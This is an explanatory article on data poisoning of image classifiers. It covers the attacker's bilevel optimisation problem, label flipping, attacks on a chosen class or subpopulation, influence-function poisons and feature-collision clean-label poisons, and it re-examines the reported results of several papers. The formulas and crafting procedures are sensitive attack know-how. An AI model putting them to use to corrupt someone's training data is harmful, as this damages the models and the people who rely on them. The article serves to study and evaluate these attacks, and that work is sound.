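# Data poisoning of image classifiers: attacks on chosen classes, single-image poisons and transfer learning

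## What data poisoning is and how its success is measured

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker inserts crafted examples, or alters existing ones, so that a model trained on the data behaves as the attacker wants. Image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes, are vulnerable because their developers gather training images from the web in quantities too large to inspect. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that one such collection, Open Images, holds about 9 million samples, many of them from unknown sources.

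### How training works, and where a poison enters

A classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. For each image it returns a probability for every class. Training compares these probabilities with the image's label by means of a loss, a number that is small when the correct label has a high probability. With the usual choice, cross-entropy, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability: about 0.1 if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives it only 0.1. Write $w$ for the weights and $\ell(x,y;w)$ for the loss on an image $x$ with label $y$. Training on a dataset $D$ then looks for weights that make the total small:

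$$L(w;D)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(x,y;w)$$

The search uses the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The training program computes the gradient on a small batch of images, moves every weight a little in the opposite direction, and repeats this over many passes through the data. Each training image, poisoned or not, affects the model only through the gradient it contributes to these steps.

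To understand data poisoning, it helps to divide a deep network into two parts. All layers but the last form the feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector of numbers called its features. The last layer is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, and the network predicts the class with the largest sum. The boundary between two classes is therefore a flat surface in the space of feature vectors, and an image's label depends on which side of that surface its features fall.

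In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used transfer learning to turn InceptionV3, a pretrained network, into a classifier that tells dogs from fish. They froze its feature extractor, which converts each image into 2,048 numbers, and trained only the final layer, on 900 photographs of each class. Training could therefore move only the flat boundary between the two classes in feature space. Anyone who downloads the same pretrained network can compute exactly where a given photograph will land in that space.

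End-to-end fine-tuning would start from the same pretrained weights but adjust every layer on the dog and fish photographs, so the features of every image, including the poisons, would change during training. Training from scratch would start from random weights, so the attacker would have no finished extractor to examine beforehand. Few developers would train from scratch for such a small task. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that even 2,500 images are too few for a network trained this way to do well on new images.

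Papers use different terms for these training setups. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses "fine-tuning" for training with a frozen feature extractor, while Shafahi and colleagues use "end-to-end training" for an experiment that began from pretrained weights. It therefore helps to check which layers were updated in each experiment.

### Four aims

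Someone attacking the dog-and-fish classifier may have one of several goals. One is to lower its accuracy on all photographs until it is useless. Another is to make it misclassify a chosen class, so that it labels fish as dogs but still labels dogs correctly. A narrower goal is to make it label one particular photograph of a fish, the target image, as a dog. Dog is then the base class, which is both the label the attacker wants for the target image and the class of the photographs used to make the poisons. The attacker might also plant a backdoor, so that the classifier gives the attacker's label to photographs that carry a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner, and works normally on photographs without one.

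Attacks on overall accuracy are usually called availability or indiscriminate poisoning, and attacks on a target image are usually called targeted poisoning. Attacks on a chosen class have no settled name. The nearest entry in the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, is subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker chooses a group of examples with shared features and tries to corrupt the predictions for all of them. Cinà and colleagues illustrate indiscriminate poisoning with an attacker who rotates a street-sign classifier's boundary until the classifier labels stop signs as speed limits, which is effectively damage to a class.

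The aims also differ in how soon the victim would notice the attack. NIST observes that an attack on overall accuracy usually shows up in routine performance figures. An attack on one target image is harder to notice because it changes only one prediction among thousands.

Data poisoning alters a model through its training data and leaves the test input alone. This distinguishes it from the better-known adversarial example, in which the attacker changes a test input, often imperceptibly, until an already trained model gets it wrong. The difference matters when the attacker cannot alter the test input. Shafahi and colleagues give the examples of face recognition at a staffed security desk and a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails but cannot edit them. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, adds that the effects of poisoning can be long-lasting because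 the corruption is in the model itself. Backdoor attacks require access to both the training data, to insert poisons, and the test image, to add the trigger.

### The attacker's problem

All four aims fit one formula. Let $D$ be the clean training data, $P$ the poisons, and $\mathcal{C}$ the collection of poison sets that the attacker is able or willing to use. The attacker solves

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}} A\big(w^{*}(P)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{*}(P)\in\arg\min_{w} L(w;\,D\cup P)$$

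The condition on the right describes the victim's training, where $w^{*}(P)$ is the weights that result from training on clean and poisoned data together. On the left, $A$ is the attacker's loss, evaluated at those weights. For a target image $x_t$ and base class $b$, it is $A(w)=\ell(x_t,b;w)$, which is small when the trained model puts the target image into the base class. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this version. To attack a chosen class, the attacker sets $A$ to minus the average loss on images of that class, because the goal is a high loss. To attack overall accuracy, the attacker uses minus the average loss over all classes. For a backdoor, $A$ is the average loss on images with the trigger, measured against the label the attacker wants them to receive.

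The set $\mathcal{C}$ defines the practical limits on the attacker's changes. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), for example, it contains only changes that stay below a fixed size at every pixel and alter only the images the attacker controls.

This is a two-level (or "bilevel") optimisation, one minimisation inside another, and it is hard because the poisons affect the attacker's loss only through the outcome of training. To score one candidate set of poisons exactly, the attacker has to train a model on it. To improve the set, the attacker needs to know how changing one pixel of one poison would change the final weights, which means tracing the effect back through the entire training run, as *Witches' Brew* (2020) explains. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, they made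 200 passes in batches of 128, or about 78,000 weight updates. *MetaPoison* (2020) calls the exact calculation intractable for deep networks. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with different final weights, so the attacker is optimising against a model that the victim may never have. Practical attacks on deep networks solve an easier substitute problem, and the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats the other families of attack as rules of thumb for the two-level problem.

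### The 2012 attack on support vector machines

This line of work began with simpler models, for which the inner problem is manageable. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. A computer can find that boundary exactly, and the boundary shifts smoothly when one training point moves a little, so they could calculate which way to move a poison. They copied an image from one class and gave it the other class's label. They then repeatedly recomputed the classifier with the poison included and changed the poison's pixels in the direction that most increased the loss on a separate set of images.

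They tried this on pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0) with 100 training images. In the runs they show, one poison raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A mislabelled image without the pixel changes did much less harm. However, one poison made up about 1% of these small training sets, and the results varied a good deal when they repeated the attack with more poisons on other random samples.

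NIST dates the first poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was software that generates signatures for detecting computer worms, and also lists a 2008 attack on spam filters. Cinà and colleagues credit the 2012 paper with pioneering the optimisation approach, in which the attacker uses the victim's training procedure to compute the poison.

### What the attacker knows and may do

Biggio and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who had full knowledge of the learning algorithm and the training data, could choose any label, and could change images in ways anyone could see (the foot of the 7 straightens until it resembles a 1). These assumptions make up a study's threat model, which readers need to interpret its success rate.

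A white-box attacker knows the victim's network and its weights, while a black-box attacker does not and must craft the poisons on substitute networks, hoping they also work on the victim's. Researchers define these settings differently. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes a white-box attacker who knows the training data and the weights at every step of training, which is better read as a worst case. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knows the network but none of the training data. This is fairly realistic for transfer learning, since many developers reuse the same few public feature extractors. Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks work only if the attacker has the exact test image in advance, an assumption that earlier papers had left unstated.

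The difficulty of an attack depends most on whether the attacker controls the labels. An attacker who does can add the target image to the training data under the wrong label, and the model will memorise it. Research on attacks against target images has therefore concentrated on clean-label poisons, whose labels look correct to a human. The attacker can leave such images on the web, wait for a data collector to pick them up, and let an honest reviewer label them.

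Papers usually restrict how visible the changes to poisoned images are by limiting how much each pixel value may change. A common limit is 8/255, which means that no value may change by more than 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The limit only approximates what a person would notice, and some "clean-label" attacks have not kept to a strict one. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced two published methods and show that the first altered an image of a cat beyond recognition and the second obscured an aeroplane with noise.

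The poison budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker controls. Most papers give a percentage, which can mislead because the same percentage can mean very different numbers of images. In the tests that Schwarzschild and colleagues designed, 1% is 25 of 2,500 images for transfer learning and 500 of 50,000 for a model trained from scratch. When they held the share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed considerably, and not in the same way for every attack. A budget should therefore include both the number of poisoned examples and the size of the training set.

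### Measures of success

The standard measure for attacks on a target image is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the target image receives the label the attacker intended. A different wrong label does not count as a success. Each attempt consists of choosing a target, crafting poisons, training the victim's model and checking its prediction for the target. Because each attempt requires a whole training run and yields only one success or failure, researchers are tempted to make few. With $N$ attempts and an observed rate $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For a rate of 50%, that is 5 percentage points after 100 attempts but 16 points after ten.

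The average success rate is also a poor guide to the odds of getting one specific image misclassified, because those odds vary widely. Xu and colleagues took 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10 and tried to get each misclassified as each of the other nine classes, training eight models for each pairing of image and class. They used gradient matching, which crafts poisons whose training gradient points the same way as the gradient that would misclassify the target. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but 59% of the pairings succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

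Measuring the success of an attack on a chosen class requires per-class accuracy, the share of unaltered test images of that class that the model labels correctly. Overall accuracy is not sensitive enough. If a classifier has ten equally common classes and its accuracy on one falls from 95% to 45% while the others stay the same, its overall accuracy drops by only five percentage points.

That overall figure is the clean accuracy, measured on unaltered test images after the victim has trained on the poisoned data. A drop in clean accuracy is the goal when attacking the whole classifier, but a drawback when targeting one image or planting a backdoor, because it may alert the victim. Papers on these quieter attacks therefore report clean accuracy alongside the success rate.

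### Kinds of evidence

Different ways of studying poisoning answer different questions. A laboratory attack can show that poisons work against a particular network trained with a particular recipe, but it provides little evidence about other recipes. Mathematicians have studied the minimum number of poisons an attack needs, and their proofs hold for any dataset that meets the stated assumptions, though the models are often much simpler than those in use. Researchers also re-test rival attacks under common conditions to compare them fairly and find out which successes depended on a favourable set-up. Experiments with defences measure how much protection a victim gains by filtering the data or changing the training, but only against the attacks tested. A certificate also covers untested attacks, because it is a proof that a given prediction cannot change as long as the attacker controls no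 more than a stated number of training examples. Studies of web-scale collections, incident records and surveys of practitioners address whether attackers could get poisons into the datasets that developers use, and whether any have done so.

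## Experiments that lower accuracy on one chosen class

An attack on a chosen class has to work on images of that class that the attacker has never seen, without much harm to the other classes. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) puts such attacks in a separate category, "single-class attacks", and notes that they can succeed with small changes to the poisoned images. But in the experiments below, the number of poisoned images is usually a large fraction of the number of clean images in the class.

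### Label flipping

The simplest way to attack a class is to relabel images of it without changing the images themselves. Researchers call this label flipping and use it as a baseline for judging more elaborate attacks. *GShield* (2025) describes a typical version in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model, each on its own data. The malicious parties relabel all their examples of a source class as one target class, and after several rounds the shared model starts to mistake the source class for the target class.

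A short calculation shows how many flipped labels this should take. Suppose the classifier cannot tell the poisons from the clean images of the class, and that $n$ of these images carry the correct label and $m$ the wrong one. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability $p$ and the wrong label $1-p$, the total loss on these images is

$$-n\log p-m\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p=n/(n+m)$. The prediction changes only when $m$ exceeds $n$. Real classes are varied, so some images will tip earlier than others, but the calculation explains why it makes more sense to compare a budget with the size of the class than with the size of the dataset.

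Label flips spread across all classes do little harm to any one of them. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested label flipping on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. At a poisoning level of 20%, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one. A score averaged over the classes fell at about the same rate as overall accuracy, so the damage was spread across the classes.

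In the preprint *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) flipped labels in only one class. The classifier identifies six types of vehicle from street sounds converted into images called spectrograms. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, which is 0.5% of about 9,600 recordings but 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training data. Over three training runs, the resulting networks labelled 95.7% of test trucks as cars on average, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

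The result is also open to doubt. The largest attack in the paper relabels 192 trucks, more than the training set contained. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, so a network that went from recognising nearly all of them to almost none should have lost about 2.6 points of overall accuracy. But with 48 labels flipped, overall accuracy did not fall. Perhaps the clean network was already poor at recognising trucks. Dahme reports only that it almost never mistook them for cars, and a classifier that labelled every recording a car would have scored about 84%. The paper's more general point, that overall accuracy can hide damage to a rare class, still holds.

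Mislabelling can also be used to change how a classifier treats images from outside its declared classes, rather than to lower accuracy on a declared class. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang and Miller (2026) take poisons from a class the classifier has no label for and assign them to one of its declared classes. The network then learns the undeclared class as a variety of the declared one.

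### Altering images to erase a class

Kwon, Yoon and Park (2019), in *Selective Poisoning Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, changed the images themselves. They give the example of an attacker who wants drones to miss nuclear facilities but recognise everything else. They assumed a white-box attacker.

The researchers first trained networks on clean data, using a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing pictures) and the larger VGG19 for CIFAR-10. They then took 2,500 random training images and altered each one to minimise the chosen class's logit, the weighted sum that the network's last layer computes as the score for that class. This took 400 steps per image on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 6,000 on CIFAR-10. Finally, they added the altered images to the full training set, trained the network on the combined data, and measured its accuracy on unaltered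 test images.

Kwon and colleagues describe the poisons as malicious data "corresponding to" the chosen class, which suggests that the poisons carry that class's label. If so, the network is trained to give the label to images in which it detects no features of the class, and it comes to rely less on those features to identify the class.

The table below gives their results. The last two columns are estimates of how much accuracy each of the other nine classes lost on average.

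| Dataset | Clean accuracy, all classes | Accuracy after poisoning, all classes | Reported figure for the chosen class | Points lost per other class, if accuracy fell "to" that figure | Points lost per other class, if accuracy fell "by" that figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.25% | 89.7% | 43.2% | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.45% | 81.2% | 41.7% | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.24% | 80.9% | 55.3% | 7.5 | 5.3 |

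There are two columns because Kwon and colleagues published the attack twice and worded the result differently. The abstract of the conference version, *Selective Poisoning Attack on Deep Neural Network to Induce Fine-Grained Recognition Error*, reports that accuracy on the chosen class falls "to" 43.2% on MNIST and 55.3% on CIFAR-10. The abstract of the journal version, *Selective Poisoning Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, reports that it falls "by" those amounts, which would leave it at about 56% and 36%. The journal paper's results table lists the figures as "accuracy of chosen class", so "to" is probably right.

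Both abstracts also claim that the attack maintains the accuracy of the remaining classes, and this can be checked from the published totals. Let $T_0$ and $T$ be the overall accuracy before and after poisoning, and $d$ the number of points lost on the chosen class. With ten classes of roughly equal size, the average loss on each of the other nine is

$$\frac{10\,(T_0-T)-d}{9}$$

For MNIST on the "to" reading, $d$ is 99.25 − 43.2, or about 56, if the chosen class started at the average accuracy, and the formula gives 4.4 points. Across the three datasets and both readings, the other classes lost between 4 and 8 points each. On MNIST, their error rate rose from under 1% to at least 5%. On CIFAR-10, on the "to" reading, about two-thirds of the lost overall accuracy came from classes that the attack was supposed to spare. The attack lowers accuracy much more on the chosen class than on any other,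 but a victim who knew what overall accuracy to expect would see it fall by about ten points.

Other methods probably have this side effect too. *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) trains a small network with increasing numbers of poisons, made with a different kind of alteration, and averages the results. As the number of poisons increased, accuracy fell unevenly on the attacked class and steadily on the other classes.

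The attack also used many poisons. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have about 6,000 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so 2,500 poisons equal 40–50% of a class, although they make up only 4–5% of the combined training set. When Kwon and colleagues varied the number of poisons, each additional batch did more damage than the one before, so a small number did disproportionately little. They picked the chosen class at random and did not report the spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on the class. They also describe the poisons as "additionally trained" in the model, which suggests that they continued training the network they had used to craft the poisons, the easiest case for an attacker.

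### Attacks that also protect the other classes

Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, tried to deal directly with the damage to other classes. Their error-specific attack lowers accuracy on one chosen class without lowering it on the others. Their error-generic attack makes the classifier assign every image to one class, which they call the supplanter class. The attacker can give the poisons any label, so neither attack is clean-label.

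For the error-specific attack, they draw the same number of images from every class and treat the chosen class differently from the others. Write $f_k(x)$ for the network's score for class $k$ on image $x$, $v$ for the chosen class and $p$ for the wrong label that its images should receive. They alter each image of the chosen class to minimise

$$\lambda f_p(x)-f_v(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. This makes a picture of a truck look even more like a truck to the network and less like an aeroplane. They then label it an aeroplane. Their hypothesis is that an image containing only the features of its true class forces the network to expand the wrong class's territory as far as possible. For images of every other class, they raise the score of the correct class and keep the correct label. These images are there to hold the other classes in place, because Zhao and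 Lao found that poisons from a single class shift the predictions for other classes as well.

To alter an image, they compute how the objective changes with each pixel and move every pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the helpful direction:

$$x\leftarrow x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x(\lambda f_p(x)-f_v(x))\big)$$

They may repeat the step several times. This takes much less computation than solving the two-level problem because it never simulates the victim's training. Zhao and Lao raise the score for the chosen class, whereas Kwon and colleagues' method lowers it. The difference makes sense if the labels differ, because an image that carries the chosen label does most harm when it lacks the features of the class, while an image with a wrong label does most harm when it has all of them.

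Zhao and Lao measure the error-specific attack by the change-from-target rate, which is how many percentage points of accuracy a class loses because of the attack. The paper's formula subtracts in the other order, but a positive number in the results means a loss. For the error-generic attack they use the change-to-target rate, which is the share of images from other classes that the network puts into the supplanter class after the attack, minus the share it put there before.

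In the main experiment, the chosen class was trucks and the wrong label was aeroplane. The experiment started from a VGG-9 network with 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and updated all its layers on 1,000 images, half of them poisoned. Accuracy on trucks fell by 51.14 points. Among the other classes, deer fell the most, by 5.27 points, while aeroplanes gained 7. Flipping the labels of the truck images without altering any pixels lowered accuracy on trucks by only 8.01 points. Relabelling the poisons from every class lowered it by 18 points, but lowered accuracy on deer by 33.

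These numbers are a clear improvement over label flipping, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. The main experiment used a very low one. In their appendix, Zhao and Lao repeat it with three others:

| Learning rate | Truck accuracy lost, altered images | Truck accuracy lost, flipped truck labels only |
|---|---|---|
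| 0.000005 | 27.8 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.00001 (main experiment) | 51.1 points | 8.0 points |
| 0.00004 | 66.6 points | 25.5 points |
| 0.0001 | 65.9 points | 41.3 points |

At the highest rate, plain label flipping lowered accuracy on trucks by 41 points and on every other class by no more than about 3. Label flipping can therefore target a single class fairly precisely, and its poor results in the main experiment seem to come largely from training that was too gentle for it to take effect. That training was also short, with about 160 weight updates (20 passes over 1,000 images in batches of 128), compared with roughly 78,000 when Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks from scratch.

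The poisoning budget matters just as much. If the 500 poisons came equally from ten classes, about 50 were mislabelled trucks, and the clean half of the data included about 50 correctly labelled trucks. That is close to the tipping point in the calculation for label flipping. With only 100 poisons among the 1,000 images, accuracy on trucks fell by 7.9 points. When Zhao and Lao kept the poisoned share at half but cut the training set to 100 images, it fell by 4.9 points.

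Zhao and Lao also attacked a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, by adding 100 poisons to the 1,000 clean images used to update it. Accuracy on the chosen class fell by 62 percentage points. Accuracy on most other classes changed little, but they found it harder to control than on CIFAR-10. They suggest that having so many classes makes it harder to separate the features of one from those of all the rest. The network saw about one clean image per class during this update.

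Zhao and Lao call their setting "end-to-end training", but every experiment starts from weights already trained on clean data. This resembles the situation of a company updating a working classifier with a small batch of new images, many of them from an attacker. The results give little idea of what 500 such poisons would do among 50,000 images in a network trained from scratch, where the clean examples of each class would far outnumber the poisons. All the CIFAR-10 results for this attack also concern trucks labelled as aeroplanes, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between runs.

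### Training on a single poisoned image

Zhao and Lao report their largest effects for the error-generic attack in their "single instance" setting. On CIFAR-10, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 20% to about 70% within 20 passes. On ImageNet, one image reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.87% to 6.73%, with a change-to-target rate of 85.60%.

The victim's network continued training on the poisoned image alone, so this result does not prove that one bad image can ruin a training set. Every update moved the network towards giving that image the supplanter label. With no clean images to counter this, the network can fit the poisoned image by giving the same label to nearly everything. Researchers have separately studied the effect of one poison among many clean images in transfer learning.

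Zhao and Lao anticipate the objection that their attack succeeds because the classifier is trained on one data point. They reply that two earlier attacks, tested in the same way, did far less damage, raising the error rate on CIFAR-10 by only about 8 points even after 50 passes. This is good evidence that Zhao and Lao's way of altering an image makes each update more harmful. The setting is still not very realistic, since few developers would update a classifier on a single image from a stranger.

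The same attack is weaker when clean images are present, but it still raises the error rate substantially. With 1,000 training images and 100 poisons, the error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from about 19% to 36%, while label flipping left it at about 20%. With 500 poisons it reached 55%, compared with 30% for label flipping. When Zhao and Lao trained the network on 100 or 500 copies of one poison at a low learning rate, the error rate was 41%, lower than the 55% they got from the single image.

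### Groups smaller than a class

A class such as "truck" covers many kinds of picture, and an attacker may care about only one of them. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, generalised the idea to any group of similar examples. Their attacker picks a filter $\mathcal{F}$, a rule that returns 1 for examples in the group and 0 for all others. If $f$ is the classifier trained on clean data and $f_P$ the one trained with the poisons, the target damage is

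$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(f_P(x)\neq y)-\mathbf{1}(f(x)\neq y)\,\big|\,\mathcal{F}(x)=1\big]$$

It is the increase in the error rate within the group. The collateral damage is the same increase outside the group, where $\mathcal{F}(x)=0$. The attack targets a single image if the filter selects only that image, a chosen class if it selects by class, and overall accuracy if it selects all the data.

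Jagielski and colleagues assume a weaker attacker than the one in the experiments on whole classes. Their attacker knows the network's architecture but not its weights or training images, and can only add data. The attacker also has a separate set of images from the same source, and can find groups in it by matching annotations, such as age and race in photographs of faces, or by clustering the images using features from a substitute network. The poisons are images from the chosen group, all given the same wrong label. The poisoning rate $\alpha$ is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean images in the group.

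The CIFAR-10 experiments used 25,000 training images and divided the data into 100 clusters. A small network trained from scratch lost an average of 33 points of accuracy on its five worst-hit clusters at $\alpha=1$, and 48 points at $\alpha=2$. Collateral damage was about 1.4 points. A larger VGG-16 network, fine-tuned end to end from pretrained weights, lost 62 points on its five worst-hit clusters at $\alpha=1$. The reported loss on the single worst-hit cluster was 74 points with only 126 poisons, or 0.5% of the training set.

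This is the best evidence that a fairly small number of poisons can damage a coherent group even in training from scratch. However, the results are for the one, five or ten most vulnerable clusters, which Jagielski and colleagues picked after seeing the damage. An attacker willing to target any vulnerable group can expect similar damage, but one with a particular group in mind may do much less. Groups defined by annotations, which are closer to what a real attacker would care about, were usually harder to poison than clusters. On a dataset of faces, the worst-hit annotated group lost 40 points at all three poisoning rates, which may mean that it contained very few test images.

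The attacks were also weaker when the substitute network differed from the victim's. With clusters computed by a ResNet-50 network, they lowered the VGG-16 classifier's accuracy on the chosen class by only about 16 points, and adding more poisons made almost no difference.

In the face experiments at $\alpha=1$, the five worst clusters lost 13 points of accuracy on average when only the final layer of the pretrained network was trained, and 39 points when every layer was. Freezing the earlier layers therefore gave some protection against flipped labels, probably because the final layer's flat boundary cannot bend around one cluster while leaving its neighbours on the correct side.

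Jagielski and colleagues then optimised the poisons' pixels using influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how changing one training example would alter the trained model. When only the final layer was trained, which made training simple enough to predict, optimisation raised the average damage across ten groups from 8 points to 39. Each attack took 5.4 hours, while a faster approximation took 40 seconds and reached 16 points. When every layer was trained, the faster version did 18 points of damage, compared with 24 for plain label flipping, and the full version was too slow to run.

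None of these attacks is clean-label. Jagielski and colleagues came closest to a clean-label attack on a group when they tested gradient matching on 30 CIFAR-10 images at once, with 500 poisons and eight trained networks per attempt. On average, the networks misclassified 7.2% of the images when the 30 were chosen at random from one class, and 13.4% when they came from one cluster within a class. Similar images are easier to attack together, but most were still classified correctly, even though the attacker knew exactly which images to target. On this evidence, a clean-label attack on a whole class of unseen images with a budget of 1% looks difficult.

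### Why some groups are easier to poison

Jagielski and colleagues explain the vulnerability of groups with a theorem about learners that make predictions for each group using only that group's training examples. With two possible labels, such a learner follows the majority, so an attacker who adds enough wrong labels to a group changes the prediction for the whole group. Smaller groups require fewer poisons, and a diverse dataset has many small groups. They conclude that no purely automatic defence can protect this kind of learner, because nothing in the data distinguishes a poisoned group from a real one with unusual labels.

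Deep networks only partly behave this way. Under the theorem, a group's accuracy should fall to zero when it has twice as many wrong labels as right ones, but this did not happen to any group in the experiments. The paper also notes that the theorem leaves out human knowledge, such as a carefully annotated set of test images for the groups that matter.

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) asked in *Fragile Giants* which networks best fit the theorem. They argue that a network with more parameters can memorise small groups more easily, and so treats each group more independently of the others. In 1,626 poisoning experiments with flipped labels on image and text data, larger models were more vulnerable. This agrees with the face experiments, where the attack was more effective when all 134 million weights were trained than when only the 8,000 in the final layer were.

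A group's size is a less reliable guide to how easily it can be poisoned. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) compared many groups in a census dataset and found that their susceptibility varied widely, even under stronger attacks than label flipping. According to Gupta and colleagues, the study found no correlation between a group's size and its susceptibility, although it covered only linear support vector machines. An attacker targeting a particular group may therefore have to try the attack on a substitute model to find out how many poisons it needs.

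## Experiments with one poisoned image in transfer learning

An attack on a single target image needs far fewer poisoned images than an attack on a class. When the victim freezes a pretrained feature extractor and trains only the final layer, one poisoned photograph among about 1,800 clean ones can be enough. Two studies showed this with the same dog-and-fish classifier. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, altered one training photograph per attack and flipped the prediction for 57% of the test images they tried. Shafahi and colleagues added one photograph per attack and succeeded every time.

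### Influence functions

Koh and Liang wanted to explain a classifier's predictions by finding the training examples most responsible for them. Retraining the classifier without each example in turn would take too long, so they estimated the effect of each removal with influence functions, a tool from robust statistics.

Suppose training has found the weights $\hat w$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. At that point the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now give one training example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The gradients no longer cancel, so the weights move until they do. The distance depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. For small $\varepsilon$,

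$$\frac{d\hat w}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla_w\ell(z;\hat w)$$

and the loss on a test image $z_t$ changes at the rate

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_t)=-\nabla_w\ell(z_t;\hat w)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_w\ell(z;\hat w)$$

A training example has a large influence on a test image if the two push the weights along the same line (in the same or opposite directions), the training example has a large gradient because the model fits it poorly, and the loss on the other training examples rises only slowly as the weights move along that line. Setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ gives the estimated effect of removing the example.

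An attacker needs to know how the loss on the target would respond to a change in the pixels $x$ of a training image. Differentiating once more gives

$$-\nabla_w\ell(z_t;\hat w)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_w\ell(z;\hat w)$$

which has one entry per pixel. Koh and Liang moved every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raised the target's loss, trimmed the total change to stay within a limit, retrained the final layer, and repeated this 100 times. They note that the calculation is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues, which needed visible changes.

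The clean classifier labelled 591 of 600 test images correctly, and Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 separately. Altering one of the 1,800 training images made the classifier mislabel 335 of the 591 test images, the 57% quoted by Shafahi and colleagues. Altering two raised this to 77%, and altering ten worked for all but one. Koh and Liang also altered a single training image to target 30 pictures of Koh's dog in different poses and places together, which caused the classifier to mislabel 16 of them.

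However, the attacker must know the victim's whole training set, because the Hessian depends on all of it, and must be able to alter an image already in it. Koh and Liang also required the altered image to have the same 8-bit representation as the original, meaning that each pixel value rounds to the same one of 256 brightness levels. Taken literally, saving the poison as an ordinary image file would erase it. Shafahi and colleagues instead describe the limit on visible changes as up to 2 levels out of 255, which would survive saving.

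Koh and Liang found that the pixel changes were less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. Measured in the extractor's feature space, the same changes were about as large as that average distance. The altered image moved in a direction in which the training images vary little, and the final layer overfitted along that direction, so they expected attacks to become harder as the training set grows. Ambiguous images made the best poisons because the model was least sure of them. The photograph used against Koh's dog, for example, contained both a dog and a fish.

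Freezing the extractor also makes the estimates reliable. The final layer is then a logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point if training includes a penalty on large weights. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with the results of removing examples and retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression but poorly for networks with several trained layers. Most of the discrepancy came from three sources: retraining a network from a random start can end at a different solution, the estimate includes a correction term that holds the weights near their old values, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for small, shallow networks and often wrong for deep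 ones such as ResNet-50. In the face experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, too, influence functions helped the attacker only when the victim trained the final layer alone.

### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues found a way to craft the poison without estimating the effect of training. To get an image of a fish (the target image $x_t$) classified as a dog, the attacker takes a photograph of a dog (the base image $x_b$) and alters it until the extractor gives it nearly the same features as the fish. The altered photograph still looks like a dog to a human, so its label, "dog", is correct and the poison is clean-label. The final layer receives only the features, so for that layer the poison is equivalent to an image of the fish labelled "dog".

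Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of an image $x$. The poison is the image that minimises

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

The first term measures how far the image is from the target in feature space, and the second how far it is from the base image in pixels. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them. If $\beta$ is too large, the poison barely differs from the base image and its features stay those of a dog. If $\beta$ is too small, its features match the target's, but it may no longer look like an untouched photograph of a dog.

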